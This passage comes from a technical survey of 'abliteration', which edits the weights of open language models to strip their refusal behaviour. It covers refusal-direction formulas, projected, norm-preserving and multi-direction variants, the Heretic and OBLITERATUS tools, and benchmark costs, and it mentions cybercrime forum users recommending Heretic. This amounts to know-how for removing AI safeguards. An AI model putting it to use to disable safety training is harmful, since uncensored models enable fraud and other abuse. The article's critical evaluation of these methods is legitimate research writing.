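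Labonne also tested FailSpy's version 3 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a rare outside check on an early model. It averaged 51.21, compared with 51.34 for Meta's original, and scored 0.79 points higher on TruthfulQA. On this suite, FailSpy's copy came closer to his claim of an otherwise unchanged model than Labonne's own did, though Labonne elsewhere mentions a loss on MMLU. The comparison doesn't explain why Daredevil lost more. The two editors may have removed different directions, or Daredevil may have been easier to disturb because it was a merge designed to maximize a benchmark score.

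### The repair by preference training

Labonne tried to undo the damage with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, using a fixed copy of the starting model as a reference. He avoided supervised fine-tuning because he expected it to harm an already brittle model.

The training used a public set of about 40,000 answer pairs and took roughly 6 hours and 45 minutes on six A6000 workstation GPUs. It restored the average score on the Nous suite exactly, but the AGIEval score recovered only about half of its loss. Labonne reported that the score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, didn't improve, and he suspected that the answer pairs contained too little math. Daredevil scored 73.54 on GSM8K before the edit, and the repaired model scored 71.80. That is a difference of 23 out of 1,319 problems, which could be due to chance.

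Labonne did not give the unedited Daredevil the same training, so his results don't show how much of the damage the repair undid. Preference training can raise the scores of edited and unedited models alike, and those gains can hide damage that remains. Another of his results suggests that this happened, since similar training raised the average of an abliterated Llama 3 8B to 52.26, almost a point above Meta's unedited original.

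Labonne named the finished model NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated and made two further claims about it. He said it had the highest MMLU score among models of its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, but it scored 69.10 there and the unedited Daredevil scored 69.24. He also said it was "fully uncensored", but he published no refusal rate for it before or after the repair, and nobody seems to have checked the claim independently. The model still became popular, and at one point Hugging Face counted about 11,200 downloads of it in a month.

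### Was the edit free?

Arditi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the edit has minimal effect on other capabilities. Labonne's results, a loss of less than a point, are compatible with that, but they don't support the stronger idea that the edit does no harm. To restore the scores, he needed the training, answer pairs and hardware that abliteration was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who skips the repair gets a slightly worse model for very little money, which is probably acceptable to most hobbyists.

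The benchmarks may also understate the damage. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reports that careful abliteration barely lowers scores on the usual tests, except for a small, repeated drop on TruthfulQA. When the edited model wrote answers in its own words instead of choosing among options, the rate at which it asserted falsehoods rose by twelve points. Labonne's tests couldn't have detected such a change, because his version of TruthfulQA only scores a model's choice among given options.

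### Scripts for more models

The early code could edit only a limited range of models because it relied on TransformerLens, which gives researchers access to a model's activations only after someone has added support for its architecture. Labonne needed a workaround from FailSpy's notebook to load Daredevil, even though it was built on Llama 3.

Other programmers therefore rewrote the method without TransformerLens. spkgyk credits FailSpy's library as the inspiration for his project *Abliteration*, but calls TransformerLens slow, memory-intensive and limited to a few of the most common models. His replacement reads the activations directly through PyTorch, the general-purpose software on which most open models run. Sumandora used Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, which supported far more architectures than TransformerLens. Another script from this period, deccp, targeted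 political refusals in Chinese models.

Memory was the next obstacle. According to its documentation, *llm abliteration*, a script that followed Sumandora's, can edit any model that fits in the GPU's memory. The documentation lists loading the model piece by piece as a possible future improvement. Another version of the script does this, holding at most one layer in GPU memory during the edit, so the size of the whole model matters much less. In practice, users still need a GPU or a recent Apple computer, because the script has to run the model on the prompts before editing it.

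These changes widened the choice of models and lowered memory use, but they didn't make abliteration more reliable. Both versions of the documentation warn that the edit isn't guaranteed to fully remove a model's restrictions, and the later one attributes this to a "diffuse" refusal direction, which the changes don't address.

### Publishing in series

Once a script worked on many models, its owner could apply it to each new release. FailSpy had begun doing this with a collection titled *Latest gen of the abliterated models I've produced*, which included the large Llama 3 models in their standard format and in GGUF, a format for running models on home computers. Other people also built on his files. At one point, Hugging Face listed 16 quantized copies, five fine-tuned versions and a merge derived from his first 8-billion-parameter model, which by then had only 51 downloads a month.

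The account huihui-ai published abliterated copies of successive model families. It released one of the first, *huihui-ai/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, on 23 September 2024 and credited the technique to FailSpy. The account's own tests showed mixed changes. The TruthfulQA score rose from 52.98 to 55.42, although it has fallen in most other measurements of abliterated models.

An outside test of a much later huihui-ai model was less favorable. *What does abliteration actually cost*, another LessWrong post, compares the account's edited Qwen3.5-27B with the original. After the edit, its MMLU score fell only from 84.44% to 83.78%, but its TruthfulQA score fell from 58.25% to 51.39%. This result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the models are different, but it does mean that a good score for one model in a series is poor evidence about the next.

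Labonne, who publishes abliterated models, ran into the same problem when he abliterated six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the model card for *Qwen3-8B-abliterated*, he reports that no single recipe worked for all of them. Qwen3 can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and the reasoning mode interfered with refusals in the direct mode, making them harder to remove. He had to try several recipes and improve his evaluations, and he still called the results fairly experimental.

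## Changes to the method that aim to reduce damage

By 2025, the 2024 method worked less well on some newer models. One tool developer reported that Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4 and gpt-oss were much more resistant to abliteration than earlier models. The developer guessed that newer models pack more into the same number of weights, so a crude edit does more damage before it stops the refusals.

An edit can do a lot of damage even when it changes few weights. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a hobbyist's comparison of 12 edited versions of a Google model, includes one in which huihui-ai changed only 12 matrices. Harmful requests succeeded 89.8% of the time, up from 21.0% for the original. But scores fell by 14.3 points on TruthfulQA and by 8.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GSM8K score hardly changed.

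Most of the proposed remedies keep the basic edit but choose the direction more carefully or limit what else the edit changes.

### What the direction shares with harmless prompts

The difference-in-means refusal direction may not be perpendicular to the average activation for harmless prompts. If the two overlap, removing the direction also removes some of what those prompts have in common.

Suppose the harmless average is $(5, 0)$ and the refusal direction is $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmless average has a component of 3 along $r$, so plain removal turns it into $(3.2, -2.4)$. Its length falls from 5 to 4 and its direction changes, although harmless prompts needed no change.

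Jim Lai, a developer who publishes abliterated models, proposed a correction in the blog post *Projected Abliteration* (2025). It first removes from the refusal direction whatever it shares with the harmless average. If $a$ is the harmless average scaled to length 1, the new direction is

$$r_{\text{proj}} = r - (r^{\top}a)\,a.$$

In the example, $a = (1, 0)$ and $r^{\top}a = 0.6$, so $r_{\text{proj}} = (0, 0.8)$, which becomes $(0, 1)$ when scaled to length 1. Removing that direction leaves $(5, 0)$ unchanged.

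Harmful prompts also end up at a different point. Suppose their average is $(8, 4)$, which is the harmless average plus $5r$. The table compares plain removal, Lai's projection and the affine method of Marshall and colleagues, which restores the amount along $r$ that harmless prompts normally have.

| Edit | Harmless average $(5, 0)$ becomes | Harmful average $(8, 4)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $(3.2, -2.4)$ | $(3.2, -2.4)$ |
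| Projected | $(5, 0)$ | $(8, 0)$ |
| Affine | $(5, 0)$ | $(5, 0)$ |

Plain removal makes the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts identical, but it moves both to values the model doesn't normally produce. Projection leaves the harmless average unchanged, but the harmful average still differs from it in size. The affine method gives the best result of the three, but it has to add a constant to the residual stream, which an edited matrix can't do by itself.

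Projection only protects the average. A harmless prompt with the activation $(5, 1)$ would still lose its 1, which might have been useful.

Lai edited one model for the post, Gemma 3 12B, and found that its refusal direction pointed partly away from the harmless average. Lai took this to mean that refusal combines a push toward refusing with a push away from complying, and argued that an edit should remove only the first. The tool developer disagreed in a comment, arguing that a model has no reason to represent the two separately because every answer in training that fails to comply is a refusal. The developer also argued that removing a push away from compliance should make a model more compliant, which is the purpose of the edit.

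One argument for projection holds whoever is right about this. Ablation sets the amount along a direction to zero, whether that amount was positive or negative. With $r = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the harmless average would become $(3.2, 2.4)$, and its first entry would shrink by the same 1.8 as before. Projection prevents that loss in both cases. Lai replied similarly that training has already tuned how the model handles harmless prompts, so the edit should leave that alone.

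The evidence in the post is weak. Lai reported that the edited Gemma answered harmful test prompts, sometimes with disclaimers, but gave no refusal rate or benchmark score. The tool developer tried an equivalent direction in an automated search and got slightly worse results for refusals and KL divergence combined. Gemma 3 also produces a few extremely large activation values, which made the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts look more alike than they were. Lai clipped these values before averaging, and without that step even conventional abliteration produced ungrammatical text. The clipping may therefore partly explain why the edited model stayed coherent.

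### Keeping each row at its original length

Lai applied each measured direction to many layers, but a direction that is perpendicular to the harmless average at one layer may overlap with the average at another. The next version, biprojected abliteration, therefore also removed that overlap at each layer it edited, and some refusals came back.

In *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* (2025), Lai attributed the return of refusals to self-repair. McGrath and colleagues had found in 2023 that when they disabled one layer of a language model, other layers made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A simpler possibility is that the extra subtraction removed part of the direction that had been suppressing refusals.

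Removing a direction also usually changes the lengths of a weight matrix's rows, a side effect that Lai tries to prevent in the same post. Each row produces one entry of the output, and the row's length determines how strongly that entry responds to a given input. Later layers rescale the stream before they use it, and they were trained to do so with the original sizes, so Lai expected less damage if every row kept its length. The revised edit scales all the rows to length 1, removes the refusal direction, scales them to length 1 again, and multiplies each by its original length.

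Restoring the lengths can bring back some of the removed component. Take a matrix with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which returns its input unchanged, and let $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ again. Removing $r$ leaves rows with lengths 0.8 and 0.6, and stretching both back to length 1 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

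For the input $(5, 0)$, the plain edit again gives $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along $r$. The restored matrix gives $(4, -4)$, whose component along $r$ is $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 4 = -0.8$, about a quarter the size of the original 3 and opposite in sign. The output is also longer than the original, about 5.7 instead of 5, because preserving the lengths of the rows doesn't preserve the length of the output.

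The effect should usually be much smaller in a real model, where removing one direction from a matrix with thousands of rows barely changes the length of most rows. But real rows also start out with different lengths. Lai removes the direction while the rows are all the same length, then multiplies them by unequal lengths, so their contributions along $r$ no longer cancel exactly.

Young built a version that restricts the restoration so that it can't write along the refusal direction $r$. It also fixes a separate problem in models that rescale each entry of a matrix's output before adding it to the stream, which can reintroduce a component along $r$. These models include Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2, Olmo 3.1 and Lai's test model, Gemma 3. For example, the output $(3.2, -2.4)$ has no component along $r$, but if the model doubles the first entry, the result $(6.4, -2.4)$ has a component of 1.92.

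Young's version reduced refusals by 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points compared with the uncorrected edit in the four models he tested. The largest reduction was in Gemma 4 31B, where the average capability score was also 21.4 points below the original model's. The capability lost by removing the direction more completely can therefore outweigh the reduction in refusals. Because Young made both corrections at once, his results don't show how much refusal the restored rows had reintroduced.

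### The benchmark scores for Gemma 3

Lai's main evidence for the norm-preserving edit comes from the UGI Leaderboard, a community ranking of uncensored models. A model's UGI score is higher if it answers questions that many models refuse, and Lai uses the NatInt score as a measure of reasoning.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | UGI | NatInt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.58 | 18.72 |
| Standard abliteration | 32.08 | 18.64 |
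| Norm-preserving, biprojected | 32.61 | 21.33 |

The standard edit had lowered the NatInt score by only 0.08 points, so there was very little damage to avoid. The new edit's score, 2.61 points above the original model's, therefore needs another explanation. Lai suggests that safety training had been suppressing the model's reasoning ability and that the edit released it. But the standard edit raised the UGI score almost as much without any gain in NatInt. Lai's explanation would hold only if the standard edit also released some reasoning ability but did enough damage to cancel nearly all of the gain.

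That is possible, but chance is also a reasonable explanation, since Lai reports one score per version and no repeated runs. The new version also combined projection with restored row lengths, so it is unclear from the scores which change helped. A user who applied the method to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 found that the model still occasionally complained about requests, then fine-tuned it to stop this.

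### Protecting more than the average

Lai's projection protects a single vector, the harmless average. A developer called jwest33 released a tool meant to protect everything that a chosen set of prompts relies on. It borrows a constraint from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model's weights. As Young describes the method, it records the activations on those prompts and summarizes them as a few main directions, the columns of a matrix $V$. If $\Delta W$ is the change that abliteration would make to a weight matrix, the method uses

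$$\Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

instead. An input made up entirely of the protected directions becomes zero when multiplied by $I - VV^{\top}$, so the edit has no effect on it. This is a much stronger promise than leaving an average alone. The drawback is that harmful prompts may use the same directions, in which case the constraint blocks the removal of refusal too.

Young planned to test the tool but dropped it after checking the code. The code applied the constraint to the matrix's outputs, where it guarantees nothing, instead of its inputs. The idea may still be sound, but results from that tool wouldn't be evidence for it.

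Tony Cristofano's Surgical Refusal Ablation, described in a 2026 preprint, changes the refusal direction instead. It makes the direction perpendicular to others that represent capabilities and writing style. In the simplest version of such a correction, the protected directions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the new direction is

$$r' = r - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r^{\top}c_i)\,c_i.$$

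Lai's formula is the case where $n = 1$ and $c_1$ is the scaled harmless average. A longer list protects more of the model, but each item can also remove part of $r$. If one of the style directions included part of the refusal signal, the edit would leave that part in place. Cristofano tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Removing several directions

A single average direction can also represent refusal poorly, regardless of how much it overlaps with harmless prompts. Suppose the residual stream has three entries, and that one kind of harmful prompt differs from the harmless average by $(4, 0, 0)$ and another by $(0, 4, 0)$. The average difference is $(2, 2, 0)$. Removing that direction from $(4, 0, 0)$ leaves $(2, -2, 0)$, which is more than two thirds of the original length. Removing both original directions eliminates both differences, but it also erases whatever else the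 model used the first two entries for.

Piras and colleagues use a self-organizing map to find such groups without labels. The map is a small grid of points among the activations for harmful prompts. For each activation, the nearest point moves toward it, and that point's neighbors on the grid move a little too, until the points have spread out over the different kinds of prompt. Subtracting the harmless average from each of several points gives several directions to remove. Piras and colleagues proved that difference-in-means is the special case of this method with only one point, which settles at the harmful average.

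They reported better refusal removal than with a single direction, and lower KL divergence from the original model at the same level of removal. A post proposing to add the method to Heretic reported only 3 refusals in 100 prompts in a separate trial on gpt-oss-20b. Young treats the post as an unreviewed practitioner report. Caution is warranted because the post also includes a comparison in which keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language-model judge found more than 33.

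Gülmez (2025) proposed another method with several directions, called Gabliteration. It starts from the differences between individual harmful and harmless prompts and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the directions in which those differences are largest. It then removes several of them at once, usually with ridge regularization, which weakens the removal so that the edit is less drastic. For a single direction of length 1, the usual formula is

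$$W' = W - \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,r\,r^{\top}W.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary abliteration. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it removes two thirds of the output's component along $r$, so a component of 3 would shrink to 1.

Gülmez calls Gabliteration theoretically superior to earlier abliteration and applied it to models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, a much wider range than Lai's. But Gülmez also made those modified models, so they aren't an independent check. In a comment on Lai's November post, a developer preparing a new version of Gabliteration explained that the method had ranked layers by the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. That distance grows with the size of the activations, so a layer could rank highly just because its activations were large. The developer asked to use Lai's measure, which accounts for relative size and the angle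 between the averages.

Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026) go further and try to match the whole distribution of activations. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. If both distributions are bell-shaped, there is an exact formula. For a single number $x$ it is

$$x' = \mu_{\text{harmless}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{harmful}}),$$

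where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the spread. Suppose harmful prompts average 8 with a spread of 2, and harmless ones average 3 with a spread of 1. A harmful prompt at 10 moves to $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, which is an ordinary value for a harmless prompt.

The same formula would move a harmless prompt from 3 to 0.5, so matching the distributions doesn't automatically protect harmless prompts. The reported gain is also in removing refusals rather than avoiding damage. In six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, attacks succeeded up to 11% more often than with the comparison methods. Young found no public code for this method.

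### Petrov's negative result

Several of these proposals are based on the assumption that a purer refusal direction produces a better edit. Petrov (2026) tested an obvious way to get a purer direction, topic-matched contrast baselines, and found that it didn't work (*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*).

The harmless prompts used in abliteration usually cover everyday subjects such as cooking and travel, so subtracting them from prompts about hacking gives a difference in subject as well as in refusal. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts on the same subjects, such as questions about defensive cybersecurity to match the hacking requests. Petrov compared these with a pool of 400 general harmless prompts, using self-organizing maps to extract directions from each set and then editing Qwen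 3.5 2B one layer at a time at five strengths.

The unedited model refused all ten test prompts. With directions from the general pool, editing any one of six layers stopped every refusal, and for three of those layers KL divergence was only about 0.005. The model always refused at least nine prompts when the directions came from the matched prompts, and it refused all ten when those directions were converted into a perpendicular set.

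Petrov's explanation is that the matched difference was too small. It was about a tenth as long as the unmatched one, because subtracting prompts on the same subject had canceled most of it. In this account, the difference in subject helps only by making the vector long enough for the edit to work.

Whether this can be right depends on a detail that Petrov doesn't give. Abliteration normally scales the direction to length 1, and then the size of the original difference doesn't matter. Without scaling, a vector $d$ of length $s$ that points along $r$ changes the matrix to

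$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top}W = W - s^2\,r\,r^{\top}W,$$

so a vector one tenth as long removes only a hundredth as much. In that case the failure could be a matter of arithmetic, and scaling the vector might fix it. If Petrov's software did scale the directions, the cause must be something else. A small difference is harder to estimate accurately, for example, so the matched directions may have contained more noise.

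Noise alone doesn't explain the result well either. Petrov took 18 pairs of prompts, each pair on the same subject with one prompt refused and one answered, and measured how much of the difference between the two the extracted directions captured. The general directions captured 68.9% on average, and the perpendicular set from the matched prompts captured 60.2%. That gap seems too small to explain why one set stopped every refusal and the other stopped none.

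The general pool also overlapped with the harmful subjects. A classifier found 859 matches between the pool's 400 prompts and the harm categories, since one prompt could match several categories. Abliteration can work despite some overlap.

The contrast between the two sets of results is large enough to take seriously, even with only ten test prompts per setting. But Petrov tested one small model with an unusual design, in which about three quarters of the layers use a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation. The result is a reason not to assume that closer matching must help, but it doesn't establish that matched prompts fail in general. It also doesn't settle whether removing the extra component is harmless, because Petrov measured divergence but ran no capability benchmarks.

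### Tests by other people

Young describes the evidence for methods that clean up a single direction as thin. Lai's blog posts are the main documentation for projection and restored row lengths, while Cristofano and Petrov worked with small or medium-sized models. Young tested projection and restored row lengths together in ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, and his experiments are the best outside check on them. The combination left fewer refusals than plain difference-in-means in all ten models, with the same limit on first-token KL divergence. This supports the combination as a practical method, but it doesn't show how much either part contributes.

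Young also tested self-organizing maps with four directions. They left fewer refusals than Lai's combination in only three of the ten models, so removing more directions was not generally better. The original method might do better, though, because Young had changed it, partly to correct an error in the code he started from. He also replaced the separate strength for each direction with a single rule that weakens each one after the first. Repeating the search on two small models with a different random seed changed refusal rates by a median of 9.4 points, so the closest of these comparisons could easily reverse.

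Surgical Refusal Ablation, optimal transport and Gabliteration were not part of Young's comparison. The claims for them still rest on their developers' own tests.

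## Heretic and the automated search for an edit

Someone using any of these edits still had to decide which refusal direction to remove, from which layers, and how strongly. Young writes that people usually set the layer and strength by hand, and that the quality of the result depended heavily on both.

Heretic, an open-source program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, makes these choices automatically. It tries many edits and looks for ones that lower both the number of refusals and the KL divergence from the original model. Ecosyste.ms dates Heretic's GitHub repository to 21 September 2025. Weidmann (2025) lists six earlier public implementations of abliteration but says he wrote Heretic from scratch.

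### What the program varies

Heretic first computes a difference-in-means direction for every layer. A candidate edit combines a direction with a strength for each layer. With strength $\alpha$, a matrix becomes

$$W' = W - \alpha\,r\,r^{\top}W,$$

so $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely and $\alpha = 0$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

Heretic sets the strength of the edit at each layer with a curve that peaks at one layer and falls off on either side. A few numbers therefore describe the whole edit, whereas a separate strength for each of several dozen layers would be too many numbers to search. Heretic uses separate curves for the attention and MLP parts because Weidmann found that editing the MLP parts tends to do more damage.

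The direction can also lie between those of two neighboring layers. If one layer's direction is $(1, 0)$ and the next layer's is $(0, 1)$, a candidate can use $(0.5, 0.5)$, scaled to length 1. Weidmann, whose GitHub name is p-e-w, writes in the *Heretic* repository that the search often finds a better direction this way than any single layer provides, but he gives no figures to support this.

To test a candidate, the program applies the edit as a temporary add-on, which leaves the original weights unchanged. It has the model answer a fixed set of harmful prompts and counts the answers that contain a stock refusal phrase. It also measures how far the model's first-token probabilities diverge from the original model's on harmless prompts. It then removes the add-on before the next trial.

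The first candidates are random. After that, an algorithm called a tree-structured Parzen estimator compares the better candidates so far with the worse ones and proposes new values similar to those of the better ones. Developers use the same algorithm to tune many other kinds of software, and Weidmann took it from an existing library called Optuna. The algorithm needs only the two scores for each candidate. The user doesn't need to understand why one edit works better than another, and Weidmann writes that anyone who can run a command-line program can use Heretic.

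### Choosing between two scores

A search with one score ends with a winner, but a search with two usually doesn't. Here are four invented candidates:

| Candidate | Refusals per 100 harmful prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.40 |
| B | 8 | 0.09 |
| C | 12 | 0.15 |
| D | 40 | 0.02 |

Candidate C is out because B has fewer refusals and a lower divergence. The other three form the Pareto front, meaning that no candidate does better than any of them on one score without doing worse on the other. A has the fewest refusals, D stays closest to the original model, and B is in between on both scores.

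The search can improve the front, but someone still has to choose a model from it. Young's rule was to take the candidate with the fewest refusals among those with a divergence of at most 0.1, which here is B, with 8 refusals. A limit of 0.05 would give D, with 40 refusals, and a limit of 0.5 would give A, with 3. A refusal count therefore means little without the corresponding divergence.

Weidmann reports both numbers when he compares his own edit of Gemma 3 12B with two that other people had published:

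| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Refusals per 100 harmful prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| Labonne's second version | 3 | 1.04 |
| huihui-ai's version | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic's version | 3 | 0.16 |

At the same refusal count, Heretic's version diverged about a third as much as huihui-ai's. Weidmann takes this as a sign of less damage to the model's capabilities. But Heretic's search had selected its edit using these two measures, which gave it an advantage over edits that people had chosen in other ways. The table is good evidence that the search can lower the scores it optimizes, but weaker evidence that it produces a better model, because first-token divergence tracked capability poorly in Young's study.

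A search also can't find a good edit if the method can't produce one. When Young used Heretic to remove plain difference-in-means directions from Gemma 4 31B, every candidate with a divergence under 3 (thirty times his limit) still had a refusal count of at least 98 out of 100.

### Why the refusal count can flatter the tool

Heretic counts refusals by checking replies for a list of phrases, so it can't distinguish an answer from a refusal that uses none of them. Suppose someone asks an edited model how to pick a lock and it replies, "Locks protect people's homes. A licensed locksmith would be glad to assist you." The reply refuses the request, but it might not contain any of the listed phrases, and the search would then score it as a success. Across many candidates, the search may favor edits that change how the model refuses over edits that make it answer.

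An unreviewed report in Heretic's issue tracker, which Young cites, estimated that the phrases catch about 48% of refusals, compared with 77% for a judge model. At 48%, a count of 3 would represent about 6 refusals. The proportion could change after an edit, since the search rewards candidates whose refusals avoid the phrases. The keyword count isn't always too low, though. In Young's tests, it agreed with a judge on average but differed by several points for individual models.

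Even if the count included every refusal, it would tend to understate how often the chosen model refuses, because the search picks the lowest of many counts and a count can be low partly by luck. Suppose 20 candidates would each refuse 10% of harmful prompts in the long run. On a test of 100 prompts, some would refuse fewer than 10 and some more. If the counts varied independently, the lowest of the 20 would be about 5 on average, half the true figure. In a real search the candidates answer the same prompts, so their counts vary together, which probably reduces the error.

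The remedy is to test the chosen model on prompts that the search didn't use. Young did this with 972 harmful prompts and a judge model. Models with low counts during the search generally refused less on the new prompts too, with a correlation of 0.77. But the method with the lowest count was also the best on the new prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons. The count is therefore useful for discarding bad candidates, but it doesn't reliably show which of the remaining ones is better.

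Weidmann himself writes that metrics and automated benchmarks are no substitute for human evaluation, but the human evidence he offers is a selection of enthusiastic user comments, not a test.

### Arbitrary-Rank Ablation

The search can use different kinds of edit. Inside Heretic, Young ran difference-in-means, Lai's combination of projection and restored row lengths, and self-organizing maps. In 2026, Weidmann proposed Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which doesn't estimate a refusal direction. Heretic was still at version 1.3.0 in May 2026, and ARA became the default when version 2.0 came out later.

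ARA works on one weight matrix at a time. It records the matrix's inputs and outputs for both harmful and harmless prompts. It then uses numerical optimization to look for a change to the matrix that would keep the outputs for harmless prompts the same, while moving the outputs for harmful prompts close to the harmless ones and away from their original values.

A direction-based edit treats every output the same way, whatever input produced it. ARA can treat inputs differently, as a small example shows. Take the matrix

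$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose harmless prompts reach it as the input $(1, 0)$ and harmful ones as $(1, 1)$. The outputs are $(5, 0)$ and $(8, 4)$, the same averages as in the earlier comparison of plain, projected and affine edits. Removing the direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ turned both into $(3.2, -2.4)$, which damaged the harmless output. ARA could instead arrive at

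$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which produces $(5, 0)$ for both inputs. The harmless output is unchanged and the harmful output now matches it. The affine method got the same result but had to add a constant, whereas here the different inputs provide the information needed.

The protection covers only prompts like those in the sample. A harmless prompt with the input $(1, 0.5)$ used to produce $(6.5, 2)$ and now also produces $(5, 0)$, so the edit has removed whatever set it apart. More generally, Young says that ARA may overfit the prompts it learns from.

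The name refers to the rank of the change. Removing one direction subtracts a rank-one matrix, while ARA can make a change of much higher rank, up to a limit that keeps the edit compact. This lets it deal with several kinds of refusal at once without anyone having to decide how many directions there are. Heretic still runs its search when using ARA, trying different layer ranges and balances between the three aims.

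Weidmann argues that newer models make such a method necessary. He says standard abliteration usually works easily on older models but "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. He also reports that ARA left gpt-oss-20b with fewer refusals and a lower divergence than any direction-based edit had. He made both claims in a proposal to change Heretic's code, not in a paper. Young's study, the first independent comparison across model releases, supports the claim about newer models for some model families but not for others.

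### What a search costs

Automation replaces human effort with computing time, since the model must produce a new round of answers for every candidate. In his November 2026 study, Young timed searches of 100 candidates on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, using one H200, a data-center GPU with 141 GB of memory. The median was 18 minutes for direction-based edits and 81 minutes for ARA. The 31 searches he timed took 18.1 hours in total. These times exclude testing the finished models, which an auditor would need to do but a hobbyist could skip.

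One search may not be enough, because the results depend partly on the random seed. In the most extreme of Young's repeated searches, the refusal rate changed by 25.2 percentage points.

Smaller models need less equipment. Weidmann says Heretic takes about 45 minutes to process an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. Heretic can also load a model at lower precision to save memory. After the search, the program offers to save the edited model, start a chat with it or upload it to Hugging Face.

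### How widely people use it

At the end of September 2025, Heretic's GitHub repository had one star. By 27 May 2026 it had 21,748, according to SourcePulse's *heretic*. That was about forty times as many as FailSpy's abliterator library had in April. Stars measure interest rather than use, since people can star a program they never run.

Published models are better evidence of use. In late March 2026, Weidmann wrote that the community had made well over 1,000 models with Heretic. By 10 May, the figure on Heretic's package page was well over 3,000. If he counted them the same way both times, the total roughly tripled in about six weeks. According to the later page, Heretic could also edit some hybrid models, such as Qwen 3.5, that the earlier version couldn't. This may have contributed to the increase.

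The AI security company Alice, which tests models for their developers, found that Heretic had become more popular on GitHub since February, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 31 May 2026. Alice also found a cybercrime forum post by someone who wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. One recommendation shows that the tool is known on such forums, but not how many people there use it or whether it helped anyone commit fraud.

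The NPR report says the process takes two lines of instructions and as little as a few minutes. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, said that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do on their own machine what used to take a senior data scientist. The description of the effort fits Weidmann's documentation, but the hardware claim needs qualification. A few minutes on such a laptop may be realistic for a very small model, but Weidmann's own example for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 45 minutes on a powerful graphics card. Most people don't need to run the search, because they can download a model someone else has already edited.

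### OBLITERATUS

A second tool, OBLITERATUS, appeared on GitHub in 2026 under the account elder-plinius. According to its description, it produces a model that responds to all prompts while keeping its core language abilities. It offers several ready-made methods, most of which remove several directions. One repeats the removal in several passes, and another sets how strongly to edit each layer based on how the refusal signal varies across layers.

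The developer presents OBLITERATUS as a "distributed research experiment" in which users are "co-authoring the science." When telemetry (automatic reporting of usage data) is on, each run adds its results to a shared dataset. The developer hopes to use the dataset to compare methods across more models and hardware than a single laboratory could test.

The web version of OBLITERATUS has telemetry on by default. According to the developer's own interface text, as it appears in a user's copy of the app, the telemetry records the model's name, the method, the scores and the hardware, but no identities, IP addresses or prompts. Duplicated copies of the app also send their results to the central dataset unless users turn reporting off, according to the same text.

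A large collection of runs could help identify models on which a method fails, but it would be less useful for deciding which method is best. Users choose their own models and methods, so a method could look good because people mostly tried it on easy models. The scores also come from the tool's own tests, so a flaw in those tests would affect every result.

Young examined version 0.1.4 and found that parts of it didn't match their descriptions. It listed a method based on self-organizing maps but left out the module that computes the directions. Another option had the same name as the gradient-based search by Wollschläger and colleagues but used a simpler substitute. Young also judged that several of the ready-made methods combined rules of thumb without a clear theoretical justification. Version 0.1.4 didn't run on Qwen 3.5 4B, one of the two small models in his study.

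The working methods may still remove refusals. Young tested three of them on Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same evaluation as for Heretic, but he held the results for a companion paper, still in preparation in November 2026. Its planned title, *The Selection Rule Can Reverse LLM Abliteration Tool Comparisons*, suggests that which tool performs best may depend on how the tester picks a model from each tool's candidates.

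## Measured effects on capability and on other behavior

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) compared four abliteration tools on 16 chat models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, eleven months before his study of newer models. The tools were Heretic, FailSpy's abliterator, ErisForge (which removes the refusal direction by wrapping each layer in extra code) and a version of the llm-abliteration script that Young calls DECCP.

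### Four tools on 16 models

Heretic ran on all 16 models, DECCP on 11, ErisForge on 9 and abliterator on 5. Abliterator ran on so few because it depends on TransformerLens, which didn't support ten of the models. Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer, worked only with Heretic. Young didn't try every combination, so DECCP and ErisForge might work on more models than he counted.

A tool can run without removing many refusals. Young had Heretic test 50 candidate edits on each of eight models and counted refusals with a keyword search. These are the results for the chosen edits:

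| Model | Refusals per 100 harmful prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
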